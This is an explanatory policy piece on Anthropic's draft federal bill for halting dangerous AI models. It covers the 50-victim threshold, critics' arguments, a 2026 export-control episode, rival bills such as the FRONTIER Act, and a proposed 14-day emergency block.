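Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that the threshold came directly from California law, that it did not free companies from liability, and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He promised to revise the wording on state laws.

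The weakest of these reasons is that the figures come from California, where they determine what a developer must plan for, not when the state may intervene. Cimino also compared the court process to how courts handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. The comparison is accurate about the court's role, but neither the workplace law nor the chemical law requires more than 50 potential victims.

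Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because a mistake with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. He adds that under the workplace law a court can issue a temporary order, lasting at most five days, without first notifying the employer. He would let the government block a model first and argue about it in court soon afterwards.

The concern about abuse has a real basis. On June 12, 2026, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the action as heavy-handed, possibly unlawful and without due process for the company, whether or not the danger justified it. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30 (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). No severity threshold applied.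 Cimino says the draft would leave export controls in place, which is hard to reconcile with its ban on suspensions by any other agency.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It has the same figures, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, but it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model by emergency order if the risk is imminent, according to BillTrack50's summary. Critics who prefer FRONTIER therefore mostly object to who decides and how quickly. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give similar emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

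### A prevention trigger for AI

The older imminent-danger laws are a better precedent for AI than the 50-person figure, provided that an AI law also accounts for the harm of blocking a widely used model. Congress could let Commerce block a model for 14 days when there is credible evidence of an imminent risk of death, serious injury or severe economic damage, and the expected harm exceeds the harm of such a short halt. The order would lapse unless a court upheld it. Anthropic's June framework includes a similar option, under which provisional measures end after a set period unless a court approves them. For a longer block, the court should compare the harm of blocking the model with the harm of leaving it in use, and Commerce should have to publish its range of probabilities. These estimates will be poor at first, but a short halt limits the harm from a false alarm and gives evaluators time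 to test the model before the judge has to decide.
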